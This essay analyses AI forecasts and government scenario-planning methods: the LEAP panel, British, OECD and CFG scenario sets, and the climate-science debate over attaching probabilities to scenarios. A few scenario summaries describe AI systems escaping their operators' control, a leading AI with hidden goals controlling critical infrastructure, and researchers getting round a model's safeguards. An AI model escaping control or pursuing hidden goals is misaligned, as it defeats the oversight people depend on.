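LEAP's eighth wave repeated a question from its first, nine months earlier, about how important AI will be by 2040. On the question's scale, 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity, and 9 is a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's hardly changed.

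About three-quarters of the experts stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% went up and 11% went down by more than that. The small rise in the average therefore reflects both increases and decreases, and the experts still disagreed after nine months of seeing the same news.

Some specialist groups revised their views far more after the results of summer and autumn 2026. The AI Futures Project (2026), which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all the update's authors now thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development substantially. Previously, even the author with the earliest forecast had given only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its forecast for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW's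 *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026).

These dates are far earlier than the panel's. In the eighth wave, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panellists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence existed, and expected this in 2050 if it happened at all. But that is a more demanding test than replacing AI researchers. It requires a commercial system that does better than nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The panel also answered in the spring, before the mathematical results.

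Repeated revisions in the same direction are themselves informative. A forecaster who expects to raise an estimate next year should raise it today, so that

today's probability = the average of the probabilities the forecaster might hold next year.

Good forecasts should therefore move up about as often as down, allowing for the size of the moves. In each of the last two rounds of the AI Impacts surveys, the median date for high-level machine intelligence moved earlier, and the panel and both specialist groups have now moved their forecasts earlier too. This suggests that forecasters have tended to react too slowly to AI progress, but it doesn't prove it, because they were all responding to the same surprising events, and a group that has just been surprised can also overreact. If forecasters suddenly agree on 2027 or 2028, a government should treat their forecasts as several interpretations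 of the same evidence.

### From capabilities to catastrophe

It is tempting to conclude that people who underestimated AI's abilities have underestimated its dangers too. A forecast of catastrophe has two parts:

P(catastrophe) = P(very capable AI) × P(catastrophe if AI is very capable).

Leaving aside catastrophes from less capable AI, the risk depends on whether very capable AI arrives and how likely a catastrophe is if it does. A record on capabilities is evidence only about the first. Suppose a sceptic reached 0.12% by giving very capable AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2100, with a 0.24% risk of catastrophe if it does. If recent progress convinced the sceptic that such AI was certain to arrive by then, the estimate would double to 0.24%. It would still be about eighty times lower than the worried group's 20%, because the two disagree mainly about how likely a catastrophe is once such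 AI arrives.

Conditional forecasts make it easier to adjust risk estimates as the pace of AI progress becomes clearer. The LEAP experts gave a 1% chance that a catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050, and a 5% chance if progress is rapid. A government that becomes convinced that progress is rapid can rely less on the first figure and more on the second, without assuming that the experts were wrong about the danger as well as the speed.

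The tournament offers the only direct test of whether accurate forecasters hold a particular view of long-run risk. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions whose answers were known with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, so the most accurate participants were not consistently more or less worried than the others. With so few questions, many of them unrelated to AI, the test could have missed a modest link. Still, the result means that neither side can yet cite a better forecasting record to support its view of extinction risk.

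Waiting longer will do less than one might hope to show which group forecast better. Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that this kind of competition is poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback on accuracy is slow and good short-term indicators are hard to find. Even humanity's survival to 2100 would be very weak evidence. The superforecasters gave it a probability of 99% and the specialists 94%, so it would favour the superforecasters by a ratio of only 0.99 to 0.94, or about 1.05 to 1.

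## Building a set of scenarios

Forecasting records can't establish what will happen in the long run, so a government needs plans that would work in more than one future. Experts who write scenarios by putting down whatever comes to mind will probably produce variations on a few familiar stories. A formal method makes them consider combinations they would not have thought of.

### The British method, step by step

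The UK Government Office for Science drew on more than 70 experts for its 2023 scenarios, prepared for the Bletchley Park summit. According to its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), the office combined workshops with morphological analysis, in which analysts list the possible outcomes of several factors and work out which can occur together.

1. Find the critical uncertainties. The office began with 27 factors, from computing shortages to public sentiment, and grouped them into five: capability, access, safety, use and global cooperation. Developments that experts thought fairly certain, such as further improvement in the best models over the next few years, went into the background of every scenario instead.
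2. Define two extreme outcomes for each factor, both plausible by 2030. For capability, the low extreme was AI that only responds to requests, under human oversight. The high one was an early artificial general intelligence that improves itself and can set its own goals.
3. Combine the outcomes. Five factors with two outcomes each give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 combinations.
4. Strike out the incoherent ones. The analysts compared every outcome with every other and removed combinations whose parts could hardly coexist. Thirteen remained.
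5. Have experts vote for the most diverse and informative. Their votes helped to produce the final five.
6. Write each one out as a story, and bring back the detail that the two extremes leave out.

The fourth step matters most because one mistaken judgement can remove many combinations at once. If two outcomes are judged incompatible, every combination that contains both is rejected, which is eight of the 32. The office's chapter on method gives the totals but does not list the 19 rejected combinations, so readers can't check whether any of them now looks likely.

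### A worked example with three factors

Suppose an employment ministry wants scenarios for 2030 so that it can plan training programmes. It chooses three factors with two outcomes each.

- AI progress is slow (AI handles only well-specified tasks) or fast (AI can do most of the work that people do remotely).
- Adoption is narrow (employers of less than a tenth of the workforce use AI for their main work) or wide (employers of more than half do).
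- AI mainly helps workers (unemployment hardly changes) or mainly replaces them (unemployment rises as in a recession).

| | Progress | Adoption | Effect on jobs | Keep? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Slow | Narrow | Helps | Yes |
| B | Slow | Narrow | Replaces | No |
| C | Slow | Wide | Helps | Yes |
| D | Slow | Wide | Replaces | Yes |
| E | Fast | Narrow | Helps | Yes |
| F | Fast | Narrow | Replaces | No |
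| G | Fast | Wide | Helps | Yes |
| H | Fast | Wide | Replaces | Yes |

The ministry's experts judge that narrow adoption and mass replacement are incompatible, because employers who don't use AI can't replace their staff with it. They therefore delete B and F. But if they find it plausible that a few AI-run firms with hardly any staff could drive large employers out of business, they should keep both. The ministry should write down the reason for every deletion so that others can challenge it.

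The experts can choose among the remaining six by counting the factors on which each pair of scenarios differs. Every pair differs on at least two factors in only two sets of three: A, D and G, or C, E and H. In C, E and H, heavy job losses occur only when progress is fast, so readers might conclude that slow progress would protect workers. The set of A, D and G avoids that pattern but leaves out H, the worst future for the ministry. Adding H gives a set of four in which fast and slow progress each occur once with heavy job losses and once without.

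### The five British scenarios of June 2026

Those four correspond roughly to the first four scenarios in the updated set that the Government Office for Science published in June 2026. The office kept the earlier framework but made job displacement a sixth factor, separate from adoption, because AI can be widely used without causing job losses. It also scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on every factor.

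| Scenario | Closest 2023 scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | AI Disappoints | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | AI "Wild West" | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | None | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | AI Disrupts the Workforce | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
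| Take-Off | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A high score is not always good news: 5 means well-controlled AI under "security" but mass unemployment under "job displacement". The scores mark the range that the office thought plausible for 2030, so even a 1 for capability was supposed to mean AI substantially better than that of mid-2026. (The office's annex gives Slow Burn a 2 for access, while the scenario itself has a 3.)

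In Slow Burn and Open Frontier, AI progress slows after 2028. AI handles many digital tasks as well as people do but still needs occasional human help. In Slow Burn, AI has little autonomy and adds little to economic growth, and job losses are mainly among junior staff. In Open Frontier, the same capabilities do far more harm because models that anyone can download nearly match the best commercial ones. Attackers generally outpace defenders, and some AI systems escape their operators' control.

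In both the Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios, AI matches an average person at most cognitive tasks. In Augmented Growth, employers keep people involved in most work, unemployment stays stable and real wages grow as fast as they did in the 2000s. In Transformation Economy, two American companies dominate the market and most employers automate many jobs that people can do remotely. Only half of those who lose their jobs find new ones, and the resulting fall in spending cancels almost all the growth that AI would otherwise bring.

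Take-Off is the only scenario in which AI outperforms experts at almost every cognitive task. The economy grows as fast as it did in the post-war boom. But the leading AI system has hidden goals, and it controls critical infrastructure because a race between the United States and China led people to dismiss warnings.

### Why the office added a hopeful scenario

In 2023 the office deliberately left out any largely favourable scenario. It wanted to test British policies, so it assumed the UK government would introduce none, and most of the experts it consulted thought AI would not go well without them. In 2026 it added Augmented Growth to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities.

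The addition is useful because good futures also bring problems. In Augmented Growth, demand for AI exceeds what the electricity grid and data centres can supply, and many workers are helpless when the systems fail. A government that had prepared only for disasters would overlook both problems. The new scenario also lets planners test their policies in a well-coordinated world. The earlier set included no such world, as the Government Office for Science had given no 2023 scenario more than 3 out of 5 for global cooperation.

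Scores from the two editions are not directly comparable. The capability score fell from 3 in AI "Wild West" to 1 in its successor, Open Frontier, but this doesn't necessarily mean weaker AI, because the office moved the whole scale. Between the 2023 and 2026 editions, the bottom of the scale rose from AI that only answers requests to AI that automates many digital tasks.

### Four trajectories that vary only the pace

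*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper for the OECD, took a narrower approach, varying only the pace of AI progress and starting from measured levels of ability. The OECD's nine AI indicators cover abilities such as language, creativity and physical manipulation, on a scale where 5 is roughly human level. In late 2024 the best systems scored 2 or 3 on all nine. The table shows projections to mid-2030 for three of the indicators and for METR's measure of software task length (at a 50% success rate).

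| Trajectory | Language | Problem solving | Robotic intelligence | Software task | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 hours | Speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 |
| Progress Slows | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 days | Discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
| Progress Continues | 4 | 4 | 3 | 24 days | Computer chips, whose power doubled about every two years |
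| Progress Accelerates | 5 | 5 | 4 | Over a month | Cost of reading DNA, 2000–2020 |

The task lengths follow from simple assumptions. In Progress Stalls, the length doubles once more and then stops growing. In Progress Continues, it keeps doubling at the recent rate. In Progress Slows, each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before, and in Progress Accelerates, each happens 10% faster than the one before.

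With this design, an official can check the indicators each year and see which trajectory is closest to events. Hobbs and colleagues give arguments for and against each trajectory. They argue, for instance, that a stall is plausible because training in reasoning may not carry over from mathematics and coding to other subjects, but that five years without a useful new algorithm would be unusual. Two variants of each trajectory allow for uneven progress. In one, "Forgetful AI", systems become more creative but still cannot learn much after release.

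The drawback is that a minister can't work out from an indicator how many people will be out of work. In the British scenarios, the same level of capability leads to stable employment in one and recession-level unemployment in another. A set of scenarios that varies only the pace of progress cannot show that difference.

### Five stories with two endings each

In *The future of AI*, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, instead wrote five dated stories (Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off), each with two endings. Readers need to keep only two variables in mind: whether automated research makes progress fast or gradual, and whether one developer dominates or several compete.

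CFG listed 25 factors, kept nine that it considered reasonably independent of one another, and framed each as a yes-or-no question, which gives 512 possible combinations of answers. To narrow these down, the analysts looked for pairs and triplets of answers that did not fit together. This is much quicker than judging whole combinations because there are only 144 pairs. They sorted the remaining combinations into about ten groups. Twenty outside experts, none of them directly affiliated with industry, commented on the drafts.

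CFG dropped job losses as a factor, reasoning that they depend largely on how autonomous AI becomes. The UK Government Office for Science made job displacement a separate factor. That choice is better for planning employment policy, because customs, laws and employers' decisions also affect how many people lose their jobs.

The stories show how one event leads to another, which a row of scores can't do. In "Decentralised mayhem", one of the endings of Plateau, a company publishes a powerful model, with safeguards against misuse, four months after a rival's breakthrough. The release seems a cautious compromise, but a research group soon finds a way round the safeguards. Criminals use the altered model to attack small firms and local governments, and nobody can recall it. An official can find several points where a government might have acted. But the stories contain a lot of invented detail,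 any of which may turn out wrong without affecting the main idea.

### Tests of a good set

A set should include good outcomes as well as bad ones. CFG gives Plateau a good outcome and a bad one, and the British set now has at least one scenario that most people would welcome. But CFG deliberately left out one benign possibility. It thought that powerful open models might well exist without large-scale misuse, but considered misuse more relevant to policymakers. That is reasonable when preparing for danger, but a government using these scenarios to decide whether to restrict open models would see the models' harms more clearly than their benefits.

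Capability and outcome should also vary separately, or readers will assume that stronger AI is automatically better or worse. The 2026 British set does this well for jobs but poorly for security. Its two middle scenarios score 4 and 5 for security, and the only scenario with the most capable AI scores 1. A department therefore can't use the set to work out what to do if AI surpassed human experts and stayed under control. The 2023 set did have a scenario that scored 5 for capability and 4 for safety. When the office merged that scenario into Take-Off, it lowered the safety score to 1, explaining that this reflected the story's themes more accurately.

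CFG's Plateau has a similar weakness. It ends happily, in "A bright winter", if an enormous training run produces disappointing results, and unhappily if the run succeeds. A reader could easily conclude that weak AI is safe, although the endings differ in other ways too.

Scenario planners usually avoid an obvious middle case, because readers given a low, a medium and a high future tend to treat the medium one as the forecast. Hobbs and colleagues use four trajectories, so there is no single middle one. Yet the experts they interviewed expected AI in 2030 to be somewhere around Progress Slows or Progress Continues, and the name "Progress Continues" sounds like a default. The British scenarios fall into three groups, in which progress has slowed, continued or taken off. Readers may also treat the middle group as the forecast, but they would still have to plan for both Augmented Growth and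 Transformation Economy, which differ greatly in their effects on employment.

Finally, a set of scenarios for testing policies should not assume the policies that its readers are deciding on. The Government Office for Science states this rule, but its Augmented Growth scenario does not fully follow it. The scenario relies on safety standards shared among allies that include the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance to which Britain belongs. Britain has apparently joined the standards already, so a British official cannot easily use the scenario to test whether joining is worthwhile. The office could fix this by having other countries agree the standards and leaving Britain's position open.

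The other two sets do not follow the rule. In "Decentralised mayhem", the European Union, the United States and China ban the publication of large models, and the EU creates a cyber police force. Hobbs and colleagues mention government policy among the possible causes of each trajectory, so a government considering whether to slow AI down can't treat "Progress Slows" as entirely outside its control.

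### Low scenarios that events have overtaken

The lowest scenario in a set should describe the least progress that is still plausible. In every set discussed here, AI progress has already exceeded at least part of the lowest scenario.

The first low extreme to prove too low was in the Government Office for Science's 2023 scenarios, where AI only answers requests. By June 2026 the Office was describing AI systems that plan and carry out long tasks with little human help. The OECD paper's low scenario, Progress Stalls, was already out of date when it was published in February 2026. It has AI completing four-hour software tasks in 2030, but METR's estimate had reached 12 hours by the month of publication. Hobbs and colleagues had used information up to October 2025. In CFG's Plateau, progress has levelled off by late 2026 because companies lack the data and money to train larger models.

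The 2026 British set was out of date within months. In its two slow scenarios, AI in 2030 is still "limited at producing novel insights". But AI helped to solve two Millennium Prize Problems in September and November, and these had defeated generations of experts, so it is hard to deny that the solutions required new insight. The office's lists of fields in which AI outperforms experts also look dated. The slow scenarios list software engineering, cybersecurity and optimisation, and mathematics is added only in the middle ones.

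The results count against only part of the slow trajectory. Computers can check proofs, which makes mathematics unusually suitable for training AI. In the slow scenarios, people also remain better than AI at negotiation, strategy and decisions about values, and a proof is little evidence about any of those. The office could keep the trajectory if it limited the claim about novel insight to subjects where computers cannot check the answers.

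The results do not rule out a slowdown either. Progress could stop next year, but AI would keep the abilities it had reached by then. A government should therefore keep a slow scenario but raise its starting point. Otherwise a department may test its plans against AI that is weaker than the systems its staff already use. The report should list measured abilities, with a date, next to the assumptions of the lowest scenario so that later readers can check whether that scenario still holds.

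### Vivid stories

A detailed story can seem more likely than a vague one, although every added detail makes it less likely. In an experiment in the early 1980s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations. They asked another group about the same break together with a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second group gave a higher probability. The story made more sense to them because the invasion supplied a reason for the break.

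"Decentralised mayhem" could have the same effect. A training run has to succeed, a rival has to publish a comparable model, somebody has to defeat its safeguards, and most organisations have to ignore the warnings. If each step had an 80% chance given the ones before, the chance of all four would be

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 41%,

and the story goes on to specify much more than that. Readers should therefore plan for the general situation, in which criminals have powerful AI that nobody can recall, and not for the particular plot. That situation could arise in many other ways, so it is more likely than the story.

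Vivid scenarios may also lead readers to give more weight to risks than to opportunities. When the Government Office for Science showed its 2023 scenarios to members of the public, they found the risks easier to imagine than the opportunities, partly because all five scenarios described difficult futures.

### Futures that nobody included

Morphological analysis only recombines the factors that a team chose, and even a combination that survives the elimination may not make the final set. In the worked example, the ministry dropped E, in which progress is fast and adoption narrow. The 2026 British set also leaves out that future, because every scenario that scores 3 or more on capability scores at least 4 on adoption. Yet the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected something close to it, and the Government Office for Science acknowledges that high capability and low adoption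 could coexist. This is probably the most important gap in the British set, since early evidence on productivity fits that pattern.

A deletion can also remove more than intended. CFG excluded cases in which one developer is at least a year ahead of all its competitors while the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one, unless there is an international safety agreement. These two conditions contradict each other if the front-runner is American but not if it is Chinese, at least as CFG worded them. The rule therefore also removes a future in which China has a clear lead, which a European government might well want to consider.

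Comparing sets can reveal such gaps. CFG thought an AI arms race unrealistic unless AI greatly speeds up AI research, whereas in Open Frontier, tension between the American and Chinese blocs is severe even though progress has slowed. But agreement between the sets is weaker evidence than it looks, because some people worked on more than one. Hamish Hobbs, who drafted the OECD paper, also contributed to CFG's scenarios and advised on the British update. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence advised both CFG and the British team.

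The 2023 British report partly allowed for futures outside its scenarios by listing "wildcards" beside each critical uncertainty. These were more radical outcomes that did not fit on the scale. A government could go further by giving the draft set to people who had no part in it and asking them to describe a plausible future unlike any of the scenarios. If they can do this easily, the set needs another scenario or another factor.

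## Deciding whether to give scenarios probabilities

A minister who is given five scenarios will want to know which one to expect. The Government Office for Science put estimates of likelihood outside the scope of its 2026 report. The expert panel LEAP asks its members for percentages on three scenarios, in which AI progress up to the end of 2030 is slow, moderate or rapid. Climate scientists have argued since 2001 about whether to give scenarios probabilities, and their experience is the best guide to what readers do when a report leaves them out.

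### The case for withholding probabilities

Analysts can usually defend a probability if they have a model that people trust or a record of similar cases, but they have neither for the long-run effects of AI. Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004), in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, thought the problem serious even for climate change, where the models are much better. They warned that probabilities elicited from experts may describe the world poorly and lead governments to concentrate resources too narrowly. They also expected politicians to give most credence to probabilities that fit their existing values. If so, probabilities will not end a political argument, because each side will quote the expert it prefers.

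Probabilities can also look more reliable than they are. A weather forecaster who gives a 23% chance of rain has made thousands of similar forecasts and can check how often it rained. Nobody can do that for a 23% chance of rapid AI progress, but the two figures look the same. *Should climate policy account for ambiguity?* criticizes standard decision analysis for requiring subjective probabilities and then treating them like those that come from data.

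Some readers will plan only for the most likely scenario. If a report gives slow progress a 30% probability, moderate progress 45% and rapid progress 25%, a department that prepares only for moderate progress has a 55% chance of being unprepared.

A probability for an exact story is close to meaningless. The five British scenarios score six factors from 1 to 5, which allows 15,625 combinations. Each scenario is only one of these, and the details of its story narrow it further. The probabilities of the five scenarios also wouldn't have to add up to 100%, because the Government Office for Science expects the real future to mix elements of several scenarios, and perhaps to move from one to another.

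The hardest problem is that the reader's own decision can change the probability. *Global-Change Scenarios*, a report by the US Climate Change Science Program, describes how this can lead to a contradiction. Suppose scientists leave out the highest emissions because they expect governments to act. A government could then see only mild scenarios and conclude that it doesn't need to act. Similarly, if experts gave Take-Off, the most dangerous British AI scenario, only a 5% chance because they expected strict regulation, a minister might quote the 5% as a reason not to regulate.

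### The case for giving them

The climatologist Stephen Schneider argued for years that scenarios should be given probabilities. Schneider (2006), in *Climate Change*, started from the definition of risk as probability multiplied by consequences, which can't be used without a probability. His example was a ten-kilometre asteroid, which would be an unimaginable catastrophe but isn't governments' main concern because the odds are about one in 100 million a year. He put the chance of "nasty events" from climate change at one in two or more. A report that described both dangers vividly without giving odds would make them look alike. Describing five AI scenarios at equal length without probabilities has the same drawback.

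Schneider also pointed out that an honest politician has to weigh global warming against housing, security, health research and clean water. Money spent on one is not available for the others, so somebody has to judge how likely each problem is. He argued that if scientists refuse to do so, politicians will guess what the experts think.

Readers might assume that all the scenarios are equally likely, but then the probability they give an outcome depends on how many scenarios describe it. They would give Take-Off, one of five British scenarios, a 20% chance. If the office had written two versions of Take-Off, making six scenarios in all, they would give the two versions a combined chance of 33%, even though nothing about AI would have changed.

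The argument about money is strong, but it doesn't require exact probabilities. Lempert and colleagues proposed starting with the decision and asking how likely a future would have to be to change it. For a retraining programme that costs £200 million and would save £1 billion if AI caused mass unemployment, the minister only has to judge whether the chance of mass unemployment is above 20%. That is still a judgement about probability, so the method only makes Schneider's demand easier to meet.

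### What happened in climate science

In 2001 the IPCC reported that the world would warm by 1.4 to 5.8°C over the coming century. It had previously put the top of the range at 3.5°C, and it did not say how likely any part of the new range was. Part of the spread came from 40 emissions scenarios that it had published a year earlier in its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*. The IPCC presented scenarios there as a tool for systems that are inherently unpredictable or poorly understood, and declined to rank the 40 scenarios.

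Schneider objected the same year, arguing that users would pick scenarios arbitrarily or assume that all were equally likely. He wanted the experts to attach subjective probabilities to them. Grubler and Nakicenovic, who had both worked on the scenarios, replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001) that researchers should study all the potential outcomes and not try to guess which was most likely. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) gives more of the reasoning against assigning probabilities. The lead authors had agreed unanimously that no method of assigning probabilities to a 100-year climate forecast was well enough accepted to pass review. They thought it especially hard to give reliable odds on social and economic trends after 2050.

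Other scientists supplied the missing numbers almost at once. According to the IPCC, one team put the 90% range for warming at 1.1 to 4.5°C and another put it at 1.7 to 4.9°C. As Schneider had predicted, the second team treated the emissions scenarios as equally likely (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2019, *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely*).

People misread the next generation of scenarios more seriously. RCP8.5 was the highest of four "representative concentration pathways" that climate modellers adopted around 2011, and is named for the extra heating of the planet in 2100, 8.5 watts per square metre. The scenario had no stated likelihood, but many people called it "business as usual", which suggests that it will happen unless governments change course. Hausfather and Peters (2020), in *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, urged people to stop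 presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome, and argued that more realistic baselines lead to better policy.

Some researchers answered the criticism by arguing that total emissions had so far followed RCP8.5 closely, and others replied that lower pathways fitted the next few decades better. The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, was happy to drop the label "business as usual" but thought that this alone was "just not very substantive". He was right that readers can't learn how likely a pathway is from a neutral name. But the label had misled readers, and people writing AI studies can avoid repeating the mistake. The Delphi study of 24 AI risks used the same label for its own baseline.

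RCP8.5 was a useful scenario for some purposes. *Global-Change Scenarios* distinguishes readers who can influence emissions from those who can only adapt to them. A port manager may reasonably ignore an extreme pathway that governments would probably act to prevent, but a government deciding whether to act needs to see what inaction could lead to. Similarly, Take-Off is more useful to a ministry that writes rules for AI companies than to a college that plans courses.

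The later evidence is also a problem for Schneider. He used to ask lecture audiences whether a world of egalitarian sharing was more probable than a fossil-fuelled one driven by personal gain. Of the thousands of people he asked, no more than half a dozen raised a hand for sharing. He was very confident that a proper analysis would support the majority view.

About ten years later, Ho and colleagues asked 66 specialists how much carbon dioxide the world would emit in 2100 if climate policies were mild at best. Sixteen gave median estimates within the range of a pathway built on sustainable development, and only three within the range of the fossil-fuelled one. This is not a direct test of Schneider's ranking, because the first range is more than twice as wide and the specialists were judging emissions rather than whole societies. Still, if the IPCC had published that ranking in 2001, it might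 well have had to reverse it later.

The precedent therefore partly supports both sides. Leaving out probabilities did not stop people from using them, and it left the judgement to readers who knew less than the authors. But any probabilities the authors gave might have become outdated. AI changes much faster than the energy system, so a report on AI that includes probabilities should date them. A report that leaves them out should at least state that the scenarios are not equally likely, a warning that Ho and colleagues think anyone who develops or uses scenarios is responsible for giving.

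### How LEAP misreported its own question

In November 2025, Murphy and colleagues reported that the average expert on the panel gave a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match the rapid scenario, and a 28% chance that it would most closely match the slow one. Governments had good reason to notice the 23% figure, because the rapid scenario was the closest of the three to what some heads of AI companies were forecasting.

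But the survey had not asked for a probability. It asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for the general level of AI progress. The blogger titotal, who credits another critic, Yarrow Bouchard, with spotting the mistake, showed that the report had confused three questions:

1. How likely is rapid progress?
2. How likely is it that "rapid" will be the panel's most common answer in 2030?
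3. What share of the panel will answer "rapid"?

The institute asked the third question, described it in a footnote as the second, and reported the results as answers to the first.

Two imaginary panellists show why this matters. The first is 60% sure that progress will be slow and expects almost everyone to agree once the facts are in. She thinks that 98% of the panel will choose "slow" if progress is slow, and 3% if it isn't. The share she should expect is

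0.6 × 98% + 0.4 × 3% = 60%.

The second panellist is certain that the results will be mixed and that 60% of the panel will choose "slow" and 40% "moderate", so he also answers 60%. "A 60% chance of slow progress" would accurately report the first panellist's answer but not his. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* compares this to an election, where a forecast that Joe Biden will win 55% of the vote does not mean he has a 55% chance of winning.

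A split panel is quite plausible. In LEAP's slow scenario, AI rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems, and household robots can unload a dishwasher with occasional help. The mathematical results of autumn 2026 already go beyond that level of problem-solving, but household robots in 2030 may be no better than the scenario describes. The panellists would have to decide whether the problem-solving or the robots should count for more.

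The best answer also depends on how the institute scores it. According to titotal, LEAP penalises the square of the error, which makes 60% the best answer for the first panellist. If it penalised the size of the error without squaring it, her best answer would be 98%, the share she expects in the more likely case. Few people probably worked this out during a long survey.

The published 23% is therefore compatible with very different beliefs about rapid progress. If a respondent expects a share a of the panel to choose "rapid" when progress is rapid, and a share b when it is not, an answer of 23% implies a probability of

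p = (23% − b) / (a − b).

| Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid (a) | Share choosing "rapid" if it is not (b) | Implied probability of rapid progress (p) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 98% | 3% | 21% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |

The error hardly matters when agreement is nearly unanimous, but in the last row the report would have overstated the probability more than fivefold. Nobody knows which row is closest, because the survey did not ask respondents what they expected of their colleagues.

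It is unclear which question the respondents answered. The question and its scenarios filled three and a half pages, and nothing at the end reminded respondents what was being asked. David Mathers, a superforecaster who took part, admitted that he had misread it. If most of the others also read it as a plain question about probability, then the report's first description of the 23% was roughly right, but only by luck.

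### The correction and the defence

By 2 December 2025 the institute had changed the wording in its report and online announcement. The report now says that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panellists will choose the rapid scenario as the closest match. At least one other website has hosted a copy of the uncorrected version, so an adviser who sees the figure quoted as a probability should check its source.

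The institute defends the question itself because, even though people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, it can count the panel's votes and reward whoever predicted them best. titotal accepted this as a reason to ask some questions that can be scored, but it doesn't justify reporting the answers as anything other than predictions of the panel's votes.

Ezra Karger, one of the report's authors, also argued that such a question separates a person's own bias from their knowledge of the field. A stubborn panellist who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still give a useful forecast of what the others will say. titotal replied that one question cannot separate the two. An answer of 50% might come from someone who thinks rapid progress has an even chance, or from someone who thinks the panel will vote at random.

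Finally, Karger said the error had little effect on the report's five main findings, each of which was also supported by other evidence. That is fair to the report as a whole. But only a handful of its 18 questions dealt with AI progress in general, and readers often quote a single figure from a long document.

A better survey would ask for the plain probability first, as titotal suggests, and governments could use that answer straight away. It could then ask how likely "rapid" is to be the panel's most common answer, and what share of the panel would choose it if progress were rapid. The institute could score the prediction of the most common answer in 2030, and the prediction of the share if rapid progress occurred.

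### Options between one number and none

An author who can't defend an exact probability may still be able to defend a range. Ha-Duong (2012), in *Review of risk and uncertainty concepts for climate change assessments*, explains such "imprecise probabilities" with a bag of 100 marbles. Someone who knows only that between 30 and 50 of them are black can say only that the chance of drawing a black one is between 30% and 50%. Bets can reveal a range too. If a rational person buys a ticket for a €100 prize at €30 and would sell it for €50, an observer learns only that they put the chance of winning between 30% and 50%.

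A range of probabilities is enough when the threshold for action lies outside it. If experts put the chance of severe job losses between 10% and 30%, a safeguard that is worthwhile above 5% is justified, and one that is worthwhile only above 40% is not. The range does not settle whether to adopt a safeguard with a 20% threshold, and the report should say so. Ranges can still lead to firm conclusions. Ha-Duong cites a climate study by Elmar Kriegler that used imprecise probabilities and found it very unlikely that warming this century would stay below 2°C without new policies. However, the ends of a range are also judgements, and a cautious author can make the range so wide that it rules nothing out.

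Giving probabilities to broad classes of scenarios suits a government that has to divide a budget. *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?* (Dessai and Hulme, 2004) argues that a single scenario has practically no probability, but that people can judge whether one cluster of similar futures is more likely than another. For AI, the classes should be defined by something measurable, such as the length of software task that AI can complete by the end of 2030. They must not overlap, and together they must cover every possibility, including progress slower than anyone expects. LEAP gave respondents no option below its slow scenario, so that scenario had to cover all slower futures as well.

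The number of options can influence experts' answers. Ho and colleagues cite evidence that people tend to start from an equal share for each option, so offering three scenarios pulls every answer towards 33%. They therefore divided future emissions into six ranges and asked experts to compare them two at a time, saying which was more likely and by how much. They used the 15 comparisons to calculate a probability distribution for each expert. Changing the boundaries between the ranges made no significant difference to the median estimates. A survey on AI could use the same method, or give different groups of experts different boundaries and compare the results.

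Conditional forecasts estimate what would follow from a scenario without estimating how likely the scenario is, as LEAP's later waves did for harms and benefits. Dessai and Hulme saw considerable scope for combining scenarios with probabilities in climate policy, since human choices make the scenarios so hard to predict. Conditional forecasts are the best choice when the reader can influence the condition, as a minister considering a law can. They are less useful to a hospital or a local council, which can't choose how fast AI advances and has to prepare for whatever happens.

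When experts hold different theories, their individual weights tell the reader more than any combined figure. Suppose three advisers give the following probabilities.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Adviser 2 | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Adviser 3 | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Average | 30% | 37% | 33% |

The average makes the advisers look as if they had no idea, although each has a definite view. A minister who sees the rows can ask Advisers 1 and 3 what they disagree about. This works for a small group whose members explain their reasons. For larger groups, Ho and colleagues drew every expert's distribution on one chart and shaded the area containing the central half, which showed both the common ground and the outliers. Some people they approached refused to take part because they objected to giving scenarios probabilities at all. A report should record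 such refusals, or readers will think the experts agree more about the method than they do.

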